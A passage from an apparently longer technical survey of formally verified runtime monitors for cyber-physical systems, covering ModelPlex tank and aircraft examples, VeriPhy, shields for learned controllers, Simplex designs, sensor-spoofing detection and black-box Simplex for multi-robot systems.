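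⟨α*⟩(x = x⁺ and f = f⁺ and t = t⁺).

When this formula is true, the model allows the observed change. Every run of the model is safe, so the new state is safe too. The monitor thus needs an "all runs" statement to show that the model is safe and a "some run" statement to compare the model with reality.

A computer cannot evaluate this formula quickly, because it contains a loop, an open choice and a differential equation. The theorem prover KeYmaera X therefore simplifies it before the machine ever runs:

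1. It replaces "any number of repetitions" with a single one, since the monitor will run in every cycle anyway.
2. It substitutes the observed flow f⁺ for the open choice and keeps the limits on that choice as conditions.
3. It solves the differential equation, which gives a level of x + f⁺t⁺ after t⁺ seconds.
4. It removes the remaining references to "every moment in between" by algebra.

What remains is plain arithmetic:

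−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε, x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0.

The prover could not establish these conditions for all cases in advance, so the monitor checks them for the current case. The arithmetic implies the "some run" formula, so a pass is reliable. The converse may not hold. For example, a monitor that missed a sample would reject a change that two cycles of the model could explain.

### Three monitors on one tank

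Mitsch and Platzer derive three monitors from the same model. The controller monitor checks each command before the valves receive it. The model monitor compares successive samples, using the arithmetic above. The prediction monitor also checks commands before they take effect, but it allows for physics that departs from the equations by a limited amount.

Suppose the level is 9.5 litres and the cycle lasts one second. The maximum permitted inflow is then (10 − 9.5)/1 = 0.5 litres per second. If the controller commands 0.8, the controller monitor rejects the command and substitutes a fallback, such as draining the tank. Without the monitor, the tank would hold 10.3 litres a second later.

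A command of 0.4 litres per second passes, and the model predicts a level of 9.9 litres. But suppose a faulty valve lets in another 0.2 litres per second that the model does not include. The water passes the 10-litre limit after 0.83 seconds and reaches 10.1 litres by the next sample. The model monitor then reports a violation because the level should be 9.9 litres, but the overflow has already happened. The controller monitor reports nothing because the command was permitted.

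If the designers had expected a stray inflow of up to 0.2, they could have added a prediction monitor with that bound. It would require f + 0.2 ≤ 0.5 and would have rejected the command of 0.4. The largest command it accepts is 0.3, which with a stray inflow of 0.2 brings the level to exactly 10. The monitor also makes the tank fill more slowly near the top, even when the valve is sound. It doesn't protect against stray inflows above 0.2. With the same command of 0.3, a stray inflow of 0.3 would again bring the level to 10.1.

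The model monitor is more useful further from the limit. With the same leak and the same command at a level of 5 litres, the level would reach 5.6 litres instead of 5.4, and the monitor would raise the alarm while the tank was still half empty. In a similar case simulated by Mitsch and Platzer, the controller ran every two seconds. The controller monitor stopped an unsafe command at 4 seconds. An unmodelled inflow began at 12 seconds, and the model monitor detected it at 14, early enough for the fallback to keep the tank below its limit. Frequent alarms from the model monitor suggest that the designers should revise the model.

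No real level sensor would match x + f⁺t⁺ exactly, so a monitor built from the exact model would trigger the fallback constantly. Designers can widen the model to allow for limited sensor error, clock drift and flow disturbance, then derive the monitor from the wider model.

### The theorems and their premises

Mitsch and Platzer prove a theorem for each monitor. All three assume that designers have proved the model safe.

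| Monitor | Further premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The first state meets the starting condition, and every pair of successive samples passes | The latest sampled state is safe, and the invariant holds there |
| Controller | The invariant holds now, and the command passes | The model permits the command, the invariant still holds, and the physical part of the model can continue from there |
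| Prediction | The invariant holds now, the command passes, the next decision comes within ε, and the physics stays within the stated bound | The invariant holds at every moment until the next decision |

The theorems also require that quantities that are constant in the model, such as the tank's capacity, stay constant. The water temperature may change, because neither the model nor the monitor refers to it.

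The conclusion about the model monitor covers only the sampled states. Suppose the tank starts again at 9.5 litres with a command of 0.4, and a stray inflow of 0.8 litres per second lasts half a second, followed by an equal stray outflow for the next half second. The level rises to 10.1 litres and falls back to 9.9, the level predicted for the next sample. Both samples pass, although the tank exceeded its limit between them. Designers can prevent this if the stray flow is bounded. If it never exceeds 0.2 litres per second in either direction, the level stays within 0.2 litres of the prediction throughout the cycle, and they can allow for that deviation.

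The fallback also needs a bound because it has to work on the real tank. If a burst pipe adds 2 litres per second, draining at 1 litre per second won't prevent an overflow, however early the monitor triggers it. Mitsch and Platzer write that unbounded deviation between samples is unsafe "no matter how hard a controller tries". Without a bound, their monitors still correctly detect departures from the model at the sample points, but the fallback can only limit the damage as far as possible.

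### Producing the monitors

Mitsch and Platzer generated monitors for models from earlier studies, including adaptive cruise control, speed limits for cars, a ground robot that avoids collisions, and the European train control system. KeYmaera X automatically produced controller monitors for the tank, the two car systems and the robot in 0.3 to 23.4 seconds. The formulas contained between 12 and 163 operators, few enough to evaluate in every cycle. The older version of the prover used outside software to shorten its formulas and then had to recheck the result, which took more than 1,000 seconds for the cruise control and for the robot.

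Results for the other monitors were more limited. The new prover generated a model monitor only for the tank. The older prover, with a good deal of manual work, produced model monitors with 1,111 operators for cruise control and 19,850 for speed limits. The only prediction monitor reported is for the tank. In 2016, the method was therefore most practical for checking commands and least developed for prediction monitors, on which the guarantee between samples depends.

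### VeriPhy and the route to machine code

A correct formula can still be coded incorrectly, as Goodloe's team found. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) built *VeriPhy*, which automatically turns a proven model into a program that runs on a processor, with a proof for each stage. They tested the resulting program on ordinary robot hardware.

The example in the VeriPhy paper is a robot that drives along a corridor and must not hit obstacles. It may drive at any speed up to V if the distance ahead is at least εV, and otherwise it must stop. With a maximum speed V of 0.5 m/s and a cycle time ε of 0.2 seconds, that distance is 10 cm. VeriPhy wraps the untrusted controller in a sandbox program containing a controller monitor, a verified fallback and a plant monitor (the "plant" is the physical system under control). The plant monitor checks that the next reading arrives in time and that the remaining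 distance is at least the current speed multiplied by the time left in the cycle. Unlike the equation for the water level, this inequality can hold even if the robot doesn't follow an exact path.

The safety proof uses real numbers, whereas the processor works with 32-bit integers. VeriPhy therefore represents each quantity by a lower and an upper bound. Comparing two intervals gives "true", "false" or, if they overlap too much to decide, "unknown". Bohrer and colleagues proved that a "true" or "false" result is always correct for the real numbers inside the intervals. The sandbox uses the fallback whenever the controller monitor's result is "unknown". CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof, then translates the sandbox into machine code for common processors.

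The robot is guaranteed to stay safe as long as the model is proven, the sensor readings are correct and the plant monitor passes. The guarantee also depends on unverified parts, including the software that solves arithmetic subproblems, the drivers for the sensors and motors, and the memory protection that keeps the untrusted controller from interfering with the sandbox. If the plant monitor fails, the program leaves its control loop and runs the user's own code, which may attempt a recovery. Bohrer and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee safety in that case.

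Engineers could also verify the controller's code instead of monitoring its commands. *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (2025) combines a logic for Java programs with differential dynamic logic, and applies both to a car whose Java controller has to stop it at a stop sign. Code verified this way doesn't need a controller monitor. As Platzer notes, physics has no source code to verify, so the car's motion would still need a monitor.

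### How often a real controller complies

A proven model is of little use at run time if the system rarely complies with it. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) measured compliance for Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. Ishii adapted a ground-robot model by Bohrer and others, proved it again in KeYmaera X, and wrote the monitor by hand in the style of ModelPlex. The model, which contains no obstacles, describes a vehicle that steers towards a point on its planned path and must arrive near it at roughly the right speed.

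Ishii ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, in a simple simulator and a more detailed one, and cut the recorded drives into a few thousand short stretches. With tolerances of 0.2 m for position and 0.8 m/s for speed, 83.9% of the stretches in the simple simulator and 77.3% in the detailed one met the starting condition, passed every check and reached their target point. Tightening the position tolerance to 0.05 m lowered these figures to 63.9% and 43.7%.

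No stretch at any setting passed all the checks and then missed its target. This encouraging result is experimental and doesn't follow from the proof. The proof of arrival is a "some run" statement, so it shows only that some permitted commands would take the vehicle to the target, and Autoware might not choose them.

The proof does not cover the remaining 16% or 23% of stretches, although most of them were probably harmless. Ishii's monitor analysed recordings, so these failures had no consequences. On a moving car, each violation would require a fallback, and a car that abandoned its plan this often would be of little use. Zheng and colleagues note more generally that producing a monitor is not enough for run-time assurance, and Ishii leaves enforcement to future work.

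### Learned controllers and adaptive shields

A controller monitor examines only the command, so it can also supervise a learned controller. Ishii mentions that Prebet and colleagues have used ModelPlex to build a safeguard for a neural network that controls a vehicle. Such a safeguard, called a shield in reinforcement learning, overrides any action that the proven model does not permit.

A shield based on a pessimistic model makes the system needlessly slow. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) let the shield relax as the system learns about its surroundings. In one example, a train must stop before a given point on the track. A command u produces an actual acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are not known in advance. The designers prove the shield safe for any θ and φ within certain bounds, without fixing the values of those bounds. During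 the journey, the system measures its acceleration and uses statistical inference to tighten the bounds.

The shield always assumes the weakest braking that the current bounds allow, which is the lowest possible θ times the commanded braking rate, minus the highest possible φ. Suppose the train travels at 20 m/s with a full braking command of 1 m/s². If θ could be as low as 0.7 and φ as high as 0.1, the shield assumes a braking rate of 0.6 m/s² and reserves 333 m for stopping. If measurements raise the lower bound on θ to 0.95 and reduce the upper bound on φ to 0.05, the assumed rate rises to 0.9 m/s² and 222 m is enough. Feng and colleagues require that tighter bounds never make a state unsafe if the shield had already classified it as safe.

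Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee is probabilistic. It also assumes that the response has the form θu + φ and that the noise is normally distributed with a known standard deviation. In this example θ and φ are constants, so bounds calculated from measurements on a dry track would be unreliable if the rails iced over later. In another example, Feng and colleagues treat the slope of the track as an unknown that varies with position. The shield then gives a measurement less weight the further the train has travelled since taking it, at a rate set by an assumed limit on how sharply the slope can change.

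### NASA's framework for black-box controllers

The Simplex architecture switches controllers instead of judging individual commands. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, proved a general theorem about it at NASA's Langley Research Center, using a version of differential dynamic logic inside another theorem prover. The monitor checks a switching condition M at least every τ seconds, and the fallback takes over when a check finds that M is false. To show that such a system always satisfies a safety condition S, designers choose a handover condition G and prove three things:

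1. At the start, S holds, and so does either M or G.
2. From any safe state, the primary controller under these checks preserves S, and whenever M is false, G is true.
3. From any state in which G holds, the fallback preserves S from then on.

In the tank example, the safety proof works for any primary controller. Let S and G both be "at most 10 litres", let M be "at most 9 litres", and let the fallback drain the tank. If the monitor checks every second and the pipes can deliver at most 1 litre per second, no command can take the level from 9 to above 10 before the next check. However, the last litre of the tank is unavailable for normal use, whereas a ModelPlex controller monitor would still accept a small inflow at 9.5 litres.

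Slagel and colleagues applied the theorem to a vehicle that brakes before a wall, whose primary controller could choose any positive acceleration up to a limit. While working through the proof, they found how short the interval between checks had to be. Their guarantee covers every run of the modelled system, but the framework does not check the model against reality. With the faulty valve from the earlier example, the tank could rise from 9 to 10.2 litres between two checks.

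### Enforcement by editing commands

Other designs keep the primary controller in charge and edit its commands. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcer that can suppress a command, delay it or insert one of its own. The designers write the safety rule as a hybrid automaton, a set of modes such as "accelerate" and "cruise", each with its own equations of motion and conditions for entering and staying in it. The enforcer uses the automaton to predict the motion between clock ticks, so it can act before the next tick if waiting would break a condition.

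In their example, a faulty cruise control follows a car that travels at a steady 50 km/h, and the gap must stay above 10 m. Without the enforcer, the controller's commands eventually bring the gap below that limit. The enforcer delays the first command to accelerate by 0.29 seconds, until the gap has grown to 100 m. At 5.22 seconds it inserts a command to hold speed, at 9 seconds it suppresses another command to accelerate, and at 10.67 seconds, when the gap has shrunk to 70 m, it inserts a command to slow down. On an ordinary laptop processor, the enforcer took an average of 4.67 milliseconds per command, and each cycle lasts one second.

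Sarwar and colleagues prove that the edited commands always satisfy the rule and that the enforcer leaves safe commands unchanged. Their main premise is that every permitted state has at least one action that leads to another permitted state. If the car can reach a state with no safe action, the rule can't be enforced. The method also works only for classes of automata whose reachable states can be computed exactly, which excludes many systems with complicated motion. The cruise control example also assumes that the car in front never changes speed, so its guarantee doesn't cover emergency braking by that car.

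## When a safety-relevant quantity cannot be measured: aircraft collision avoidance

The basic ModelPlex monitors treat each sensor reading as the true value. Real sensors have errors, which matter most when they affect a quantity the safety proof depends on. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, extend the method to such cases. Their running example is an aircraft that must avoid another whose speed it can measure only to within an error Δ.

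### Flying straight or circling

In the model, the pilot flies at a constant speed and can either continue straight ahead or wait by turning in a circle. The second aircraft, called the intruder, flies in a straight line at a constant speed. The safety condition requires only that the two aircraft are never at the same point. The model uses abstract units in which the pilot's speed and the circle's radius are both 1.

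The controller permits each option under a condition on the intruder's position, heading and speed. For straight flight the condition is

v sin θ · x − (v cos θ − 1) · y > 1 + v,

where v is the intruder's speed, θ is its heading relative to the pilot's, and x and y are its distances ahead of the pilot and to the left. The left side equals the relative speed of the two aircraft multiplied by the distance at which they will pass each other. Their relative speed is never more than 1 + v, so the condition ensures that they pass more than one unit apart. The condition for circling keeps the intruder's whole line of flight more than one unit away from the circle. The intruder's speed cancels out of that condition, because a circle that clears the whole line is safe however fast the intruder flies along it.

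Suppose the intruder is 5 units ahead and 1 unit to the right, and crosses the pilot's path from right to left at a right angle. At a speed of 0.2, it would reach the crossing point when the pilot does, after 5 units of time. At a higher speed it crosses ahead of the pilot, and the condition permits straight flight if v is more than 0.5.

If the speed sensor can be off by up to 0.1, the controller permits straight flight only when the condition holds for every speed within 0.1 of the reading, so the reading has to be above 0.6. At a reading of 0.55, the true speed could be 0.45, so the pilot has to circle. This is so even if the reading is exactly right and flying straight would satisfy the condition. Circling is allowed because the intruder's line of flight is 5 units ahead, and the condition for circling requires only that it be more than 2 units ahead.

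### "Some" values at run time, "all" values in the proof

When the next reading arrives, the monitor checks whether the model could have produced it. Because the true speed is unknown, the monitor tests whether some speed within Δ of the old reading could lead, under the model, to some speed within Δ of the new one. The model holds speed constant, so a single speed must lie within Δ of both readings. Before the flight, the theorem prover KeYmaera X eliminates the unknown speed from the formula, and one of the remaining conditions is that the two readings differ by at most 2Δ.

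A pass shows that the readings are compatible with the model, not that the aircraft is safe. Readings of 0.55 and 0.58 pass, and with Δ = 0.1 any constant speed from 0.48 to 0.65 explains them. Suppose the designers had put a careless controller in the model, one that compares the reading itself with the limit of 0.5 and flies straight at 0.55. The true speed may be 0.48, and straight flight would then break the condition. A monitor derived from that model would still accept the flight, because the aircraft behaves like the model and the fault is in the model's controller.

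The missing part comes from a proof that the designers complete before the flight. They have to show that the controller is safe for every true value that a reading allows. More exactly, if the invariant from the safety proof holds for every value within Δ of the current reading, then after any command the controller permits, any motion the model allows and any new reading with an error of at most Δ, it must hold for every value within Δ of the new reading. Mitsch and Platzer call such a controller contraction-safe.

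A monitor that required every possible earlier speed to fit the new reading would raise an alarm whenever two readings differed at all. For example, a speed of 0.46 is within 0.1 of the reading 0.55 but is inconsistent with the later reading of 0.58. The requirement that something hold for all possible values belongs in the proof about the controller, also because the proof takes a lot of work and the monitor has to run in every cycle.

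### The pairwise theorem

Mitsch and Platzer prove that the invariant still holds at the new sample under the following premises.

1. The controller is contraction-safe for the error Δ.
2. At the previous sample, the invariant held for every value within Δ of the reading.
3. The sensor is not faulty, so at both samples the true value lies within Δ of the reading.
4. The two samples are exactly one modelled interval apart, and the quantities that the model treats as fixed have not changed.
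5. The pair of readings passes the monitor.

If the check passes, the model has a run from some earlier value to some later value, and both fit the readings. These may not be the true values, but by the first two premises the invariant holds after that run for every value within Δ of the new reading. Because the sensor is working, the true value is also within Δ of that reading, so the invariant holds for it.

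The last step depends heavily on the third premise. If the true speed is 0.4 and the sensor reads 0.65, the proof still covers every speed from 0.55 to 0.75, and the controller may permit straight flight. The true speed is outside that range, so the proof does not cover it.

The example treats the intruder's position and heading as exactly known, which is unrealistic. The theorem extends to several uncertain quantities, but the controller must then be safe for every combination of their possible values, which leaves it fewer manoeuvres to choose from.

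### How gradual drift passes the check

Each pairwise check compares a reading only with the one before it. With Δ = 0.1, consecutive readings may differ by up to 0.2, so 0.50, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95 all pass, even though no constant speed could produce both 0.50 and 0.80.

Mitsch and Platzer calculate that after n passed checks the true value can differ from the model's prediction by up to 2Δ(n + 1). The readings can shift by 2Δ at each check, for a total of 2Δn, and the true value can differ from the reading by Δ at both the beginning and the end, which adds another 2Δ. For Δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.4 after one check and 2.2 after ten.

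A simulation illustrates this with an intruder whose true speed is 0.5 and Δ set to 0.1. From time 0 to time 5 the readings scatter around 0.5, including a worst case in which two consecutive readings fall at opposite ends of the permitted range. At times 6 and 7 the speed drifts away from 0.5, but the monitor accepts the readings. It raises an alarm only at time 8, when a reading differs from the previous one by more than 0.2.

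Despite the drift, the theorem still guarantees the invariant at every sample that passes. But its first premise is hard to satisfy, because the controller has to allow for another shift of 2Δ at every step, and a controller that allows for the accumulated total can hardly permit any movement. In the example, the pilot would have to circle regardless of the sensor reading long before the total reaches 2.2, which is more than four times the intruder's speed.

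### Keeping a history of the readings

Mitsch and Platzer's rolling estimator addresses this by using earlier readings to narrow the range of possible true values, which it stores as a single interval. At each sample it shifts the interval by the change that the model predicts, then keeps only the part within Δ of the new reading. In this example the model keeps the intruder's speed constant, so the interval does not shift. The table shows the interval over three readings with Δ = 0.1.

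| Reading | Speeds within 0.1 of this reading | Speeds that fit all readings so far | Pairwise check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.55 | – |
| 0.58 | 0.48 to 0.68 | 0.48 to 0.55 | Change of 0.13, passes |
| 0.68 | 0.58 to 0.78 | None | Change of 0.10, passes |

The third reading requires a speed of at least 0.58, and the first allows no more than 0.55. No constant speed fits all three, so the rolling monitor raises an alarm, but the pairwise monitor does not.

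For a constant quantity, the rolling monitor raises an alarm as soon as the highest and lowest readings differ by more than 2Δ. If the sensor is working, the true speed can drift without an alarm by at most 4Δ in total, or 0.4 in the example, no matter how many samples have passed. The pairwise monitor gives the same limit after one check, but its limit grows with each further check.

The history also gives the pilot more freedom. Suppose that in the crossing example the sensor reads 0.65 and then 0.58, before the positions have noticeably changed. The second reading alone is consistent with speeds down to 0.48 and would force the pilot to circle. Together the two readings imply a speed of at least 0.55, so the pilot can continue straight. Mitsch and Platzer require that the estimator never widen the interval, and they note that with ordinary sensor noise the interval will almost surely shrink.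 Their theorem for the rolling monitor has the same form as the pairwise one, except that the controller must be safe only for the values in the current interval.

An empty interval means one of the assumptions is false, but the monitor can't determine which. The intruder may have accelerated, or the sensor error may have exceeded 0.1. The two cases call for different responses, because the latest reading is the best available if the intruder accelerated but may be the worst if the sensor error was too large.

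The alarm also does not guarantee a recovery. As with the leaking tank, the motion has already departed from the model when the monitor detects it. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the fallback would have preserved the invariant if it had taken over one sample earlier. In the flight example, the circle is a good fallback against a misjudged speed because its condition does not depend on speed. But it has to be available when the alarm comes, and it offers no protection if the intruder turns.

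### Errors in the actuators

Commands also may not have exactly the intended effect. Wheels slip, and an aircraft may not turn at exactly the rate the pilot selects. Mitsch and Platzer model this as a disturbance. The controller chooses a value u, and the machine acts on some value within Δ of u that stays constant until the next decision.

As with sensor error, the designers prove offline that the controller is safe for all disturbances up to the bound, and the monitor checks at run time whether some disturbance within the bound explains the motion. If the pilot commands a turn rate of 1 and the bound is 0.1, the heading must change by between 0.9 and 1.1 over one unit of time. A change of 0.95 passes and a change of 0.8 does not. This case is easier than sensor error because the monitor can read the resulting heading directly. The invariant refers to the heading and position but not to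 the disturbance, so the proof needs no extra margin around a reading.

### The cost of uncertainty in the monitor

Uncertainty makes the monitor's formula longer. For a model of road traffic control, the formula has 197 operators if sensors and actuators are exact, 803 with actuator disturbance and 877 with sensor error. Sensor error increases the number from 19 to 100 for the water tank and from 74 to 206 for a train control system. All of these formulas are still small enough to evaluate in every cycle.

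The road traffic monitor took less time to produce with sensor error (108 seconds) than with exact sensors (163 seconds), and most of that time was spent checking the safety proof. Removing the unknown values from the formula is the step most likely to cause trouble, because KeYmaera X relies on outside solvers for it and their running time can grow very quickly. Mitsch and Platzer split the formula into smaller parts beforehand. This works well because a controller can base its decisions only on sensor readings, so the unknown values occur in few places.

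The prover could solve the equation for the water tank's level, but the solution for a turning aircraft involves sines and cosines, which the prover's arithmetic does not cover. Mitsch and Platzer instead monitor a quantity that stays constant during each manoeuvre. In straight flight, this is the left side of the condition given earlier. In the crossing example with an intruder speed of 0.55, it starts at 0.55 × 5 − 1 = 1.75. After two units of time, the intruder is 3 units ahead and 0.1 to the left, and the value is still 0.55 × 3 + 0.1 = 1.75. The monitor checks this value and the heading, not the exact position at each moment, because the safety proof requires nothing more. It therefore tolerates some harmless deviations from the modelled path.

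### When the sensors give false readings

The guarantee still assumes that the sensors work. Mitsch and Platzer suggest that designers can meet this assumption by combining several sensors to detect faults and correct outliers. *Safety Envelope for Security* (Tiwari, Dutertre and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that indicates how well such methods can work. The paper addresses spoofing, in which an attacker sends false values that appear to come from a sensor. After Iranian forces captured a US drone in 2011, some people speculated that spoofed GPS data had led it to land in the wrong country.

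Tiwari and colleagues worked with an unmanned ground vehicle that had a GPS receiver, wheel sensors and an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. These instruments provide overlapping information. For example, the distance between two GPS positions implies a speed that should be related to the speed of the wheels. They recorded about 800 seconds of driving without any attack and used an algorithm to find weighted combinations of readings that hardly varied. They set each combination's limits at its highest and lowest recorded values. In one driving mode, −0.53 times the GPS speed plus 0.85 times the wheel speed always stayed between −0.05 and 0.04. The weights are unequal because the instruments' readings of the same quantity rarely agreed.

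The algorithm found five modes, including standing still, each with its own limits. A monitor raises an alarm when the readings fit none of the modes. It can often identify the false sensor too. If the wheel speed disagrees with the GPS speed, and the acceleration calculated from the wheels disagrees with the inertial unit, the wheel sensor is probably the false one because both comparisons use it.

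Tiwari and colleagues call the resulting set a safety envelope, but unlike the envelopes in the earlier cases, it contains the states that occur in normal operation, whether or not they are safe. An alarm is evidence that something is unusual. A vehicle with accurate sensors that drives normally towards a wall stays inside the envelope, so the absence of an alarm is not evidence that the vehicle is safe.

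The researchers tested the detector by altering the data in two further recordings of about 200 seconds each. It detected GPS errors of roughly 80 m and 8 m, but not one of about 0.8 m. It also detected large errors and missed small ones in the other instruments. But for the noisiest measurement, the algorithm often found no useful limits, and the detector missed even a very large falsification. Stricter settings caused many false alarms because the monitor then classified ordinary noise as an attack.

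These misses occur because the detector can't distinguish false readings from true ones if both satisfy the learned relations, just as the braking monitor could not distinguish an icy road from a dry one. Better learning could tighten the limits, but limits that accept all normal noise also accept a falsification of the same size. Tiwari and colleagues recommend also comparing averages over longer periods, since noise tends to cancel out over time and a persistent bias does not. The rolling estimator uses past data for the same reason.

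A designer relying on this detector for the third premise of the pairwise theorem would have to choose a Δ at least as large as any error it misses. For GPS position, that threshold is between 0.8 and 8 m. A controller that is safe for every position within 8 m of the reading may be acceptable in an open field but useless in a narrow street. Even with a Δ of 8 m, 400 seconds of test data would not prove that every larger error triggers an alarm, and the theorem requires certainty about the bound.

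Tiwari and colleagues also expect the detector to raise many false alarms if it learned its limits on a road and the vehicle later drives on sand or carries a heavy load. It could learn new limits in the new conditions, but only if the vehicle's operators can be sure that nobody is falsifying the data while it learns.

### Checking every possible state at run time

*Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that still assumes bounded sensor error but does not need a controller that designers have proved safe. It uses RLola, a relative of the Lola language for stream monitors. The monitor tracks every state that the readings and their error bounds allow. It raises an alarm if any of those states breaks the rule, whereas Mitsch and Platzer's monitor checks whether some possible state fits the model. If the error bounds are correct, the RLola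 monitor never misses a violation, but it can raise a false alarm when the true state is permitted and another possible state is not. According to Krsmanović and colleagues, most stream monitors, including Copilot, do not explicitly account for sensor error, so their verdicts may give false confidence.

The monitor represents the possible states as a zonotope, a symmetrical shape defined by a central point and a list of directions in which the errors can act. Each new measurement adds directions, and the list soon becomes too long for a small computer. The monitor then has to replace the shape with a simpler one that contains it. The simpler shape also includes some impossible states, which cause extra false alarms. The best way to simplify the shape changes as the robot moves, so Krsmanović and colleagues had the monitor predict which method would keep it tight over the next few measurements.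 They tested this on a simulated five-joint robot arm that had to avoid a forbidden region, running the monitor on a Raspberry Pi. Switching between methods produced considerably fewer false alarms than using one method throughout. A poor prediction only makes the shape less precise, because every method produces a shape that contains all the possible states.

The guarantee is weaker in one respect, because the rule concerns only the present state. The designers have to allow room to stop when they write the rule, whereas Mitsch and Platzer's proof derives that room from the model of the motion.

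### How many false sensors a monitor can tolerate

Other researchers do not assume that every sensor works. *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) uses the logic behind ModelPlex to prove statements about two copies of a system with separate variables, so that a run under attack can be compared with one that is not. *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (2024) adds a measure of the distance between states to this kind of analysis. Both methods are for studying a design before it goes into service.

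Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, asks when a run-time assurance monitor can keep its guarantee even though an attacker controls some of its measurements. The application is mobile phone networks, where a learned program adjusts the network using reports that come partly from handsets. Checking the sender's identity does not solve the problem, because an authenticated device can still send misleading information.

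Suppose three instruments each measure the intruder's speed exactly unless an attacker controls them, and the attacker controls at most one. If they read 0.55, 0.55 and 0.40, the true speed is 0.55, because at most one reading can be false. If there are only two instruments and they read 0.55 and 0.40, either reading could be the false one. In the crossing example, straight flight satisfies the condition at the higher speed and breaks it at the lower one, so no monitor can decide correctly in both cases.

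In general, if the attacker may control any q channels, the measurements must still determine the safety-relevant quantity after any 2q channels are removed. The number is 2q because two conflicting explanations of the same readings can each involve a different set of q compromised channels, and only a channel outside both sets can rule one out. Al-Eryani proves that, for monitors that intervene only once the state has left a specified trigger set, this condition is necessary and sufficient when the honest measurements have no noise. With noise, it is still necessary but no longer sufficient.

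The monitor needs only enough information to tell which side of the safety boundary the system is on, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the whole state. In Al-Eryani's model network, this weaker requirement raises the number of false channels the monitor can tolerate from one to two if the rule concerns failures in individual cells, and to three if it concerns the total load. Three trusted counters, which handsets cannot influence, raise the number from two to six, because together they determine the state and the monitor no longer needs the other channels.

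These numbers are unreliable when engineers have estimated the model from data. In Al-Eryani's tests, a model error of a fraction of a percent changed the calculated number of tolerable channels by a factor of three. A number calculated from exact equations may depend on sensor differences that are too small to use in practice, so Al-Eryani wants designers to state the smallest difference they relied on.

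If the condition fails, a monitor can still consider every state that fits the readings and intervene whenever one of them is unsafe. This catches every unsafe state, but it also lets an attacker who can bring the system close to its limit force the system into its fallback at will. That may be only a nuisance for an aircraft that can circle and wait, but in a mobile network the operator loses the benefit of the learned program for as long as the attack lasts.

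## Monitoring robots whose control software is a black box

A Simplex design can use an unverified primary controller, but its designers must prove in advance that the backup is safe from every state in which it may take over. They have no standard method for building such a backup when the machine's motion is nonlinear. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues remove the need for that proof in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS* (cyber-physical systems, or machines run by software). Their monitor treats both controllers as black boxes, using only their outputs, and the safety guarantee holds even if both are faulty.

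Each control cycle has four steps:

1. The primary controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller adds further commands, which makes a plan that should end in a safe condition.
3. The monitor predicts where the plan leads. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored plan. If it fails, or if the check takes too long, the stored plan remains.
4. The machine executes the next command of the stored plan. When only one command is left, the machine repeats it.

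A plan passes only if it is permanently safe, meaning that no state breaks a rule during the plan, or afterward if the machine repeats the last command forever. A car's plan could end with the car parked at the roadside. A group of aircraft can't stop, but they can fly in non-intersecting circles until a person intervenes.

### An accepted plan and a rejected one

Suppose a robot starts at 0 m with a speed of 2 m/s and drives towards a wall at 10 m. In each step of the model, the robot travels for one second at its current speed, and then the command changes that speed by at most 1 m/s.

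| Cycle | State | Proposed changes in speed (m/s) | Predicted positions (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m, 2 m/s | +1, −1, −1, −1, 0 | 2, 5, 7, 8, 8 | Accepted |
| 2 | 2 m, 3 m/s | +1, −1, −1, −1, −1, 0 | 5, 9, 12 | Rejected |

In cycle 1 the primary controller outputs a command to accelerate, and the backup calculates that the robot could still stop at 8 m. The robot accelerates and keeps the commands −1, −1, −1, 0 stored. In cycle 2 the primary controller outputs the same command, but this time even full braking afterwards would not prevent a crash. The robot therefore executes the first stored command, −1, which takes it to 5 m at 2 m/s.

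A faulty backup can also cause a rejection. If the primary controller correctly brakes but the backup adds "hold this speed", the plan would drive the robot into the wall at 1 m/s, so the monitor rejects it. The robot again follows the stored plan and, if no later plan passes, stops at 8 m.

### The safety theorem

Sheikhi and colleagues prove that if the system starts with a permanently safe plan and the monitor accepts only permanently safe plans, the system never breaks a rule, whatever the two controllers propose. The proof is by induction. If the stored plan is safe from the current state, the rest of it is safe from the next state, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan. The proof also requires that the model the monitor uses for its predictions include every motion the real machine can make.

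A monitor that rejected every plan would satisfy the theorem, but the robot would make no progress. A companion theorem therefore gives conditions under which the primary controller always stays in control. Each of its commands must leave the robot in a state from which a safe plan exists, the backup must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor must accept every safe plan.

### Robots crossing a circle

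In the first case study, simulated robots start on a circle of radius 10 units and must each reach the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. Both controllers choose commands by numerical optimization, which the researchers cut short to make the controllers unreliable. In a run with 12 robots, the monitor rejected ten plans. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

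That run was better than average. When one robot was at risk, the original design switched all of them to the stored plan, which sent them out of the circle. They then returned, met again and retreated again. Sheikhi and colleagues reduced the problem by having the monitor replace the robots' plans one at a time until the combined plan passed. The table gives the average share of robots that reached their targets within 200 steps.

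| Robots | All fall back together | Only some fall back |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 42% | 100% |
| 12 | 8% | 99% |
| 13 | 0% | 94% |
| 16 | 0% | 59% |

The check on these robots is weaker than the theorem requires. It tests the distances between robots during the plan, and then whether their straight paths would cross afterwards. A plan could pass this check without being permanently safe. For example, if two robots drive towards each other on parallel lines one unit apart, their paths never cross, but the robots pass closer than the required 1.7 units. The reported runs show no violation, probably because the backup steers the robots outwards and apart, but that is not enough for a proof.

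### Fifteen aircraft

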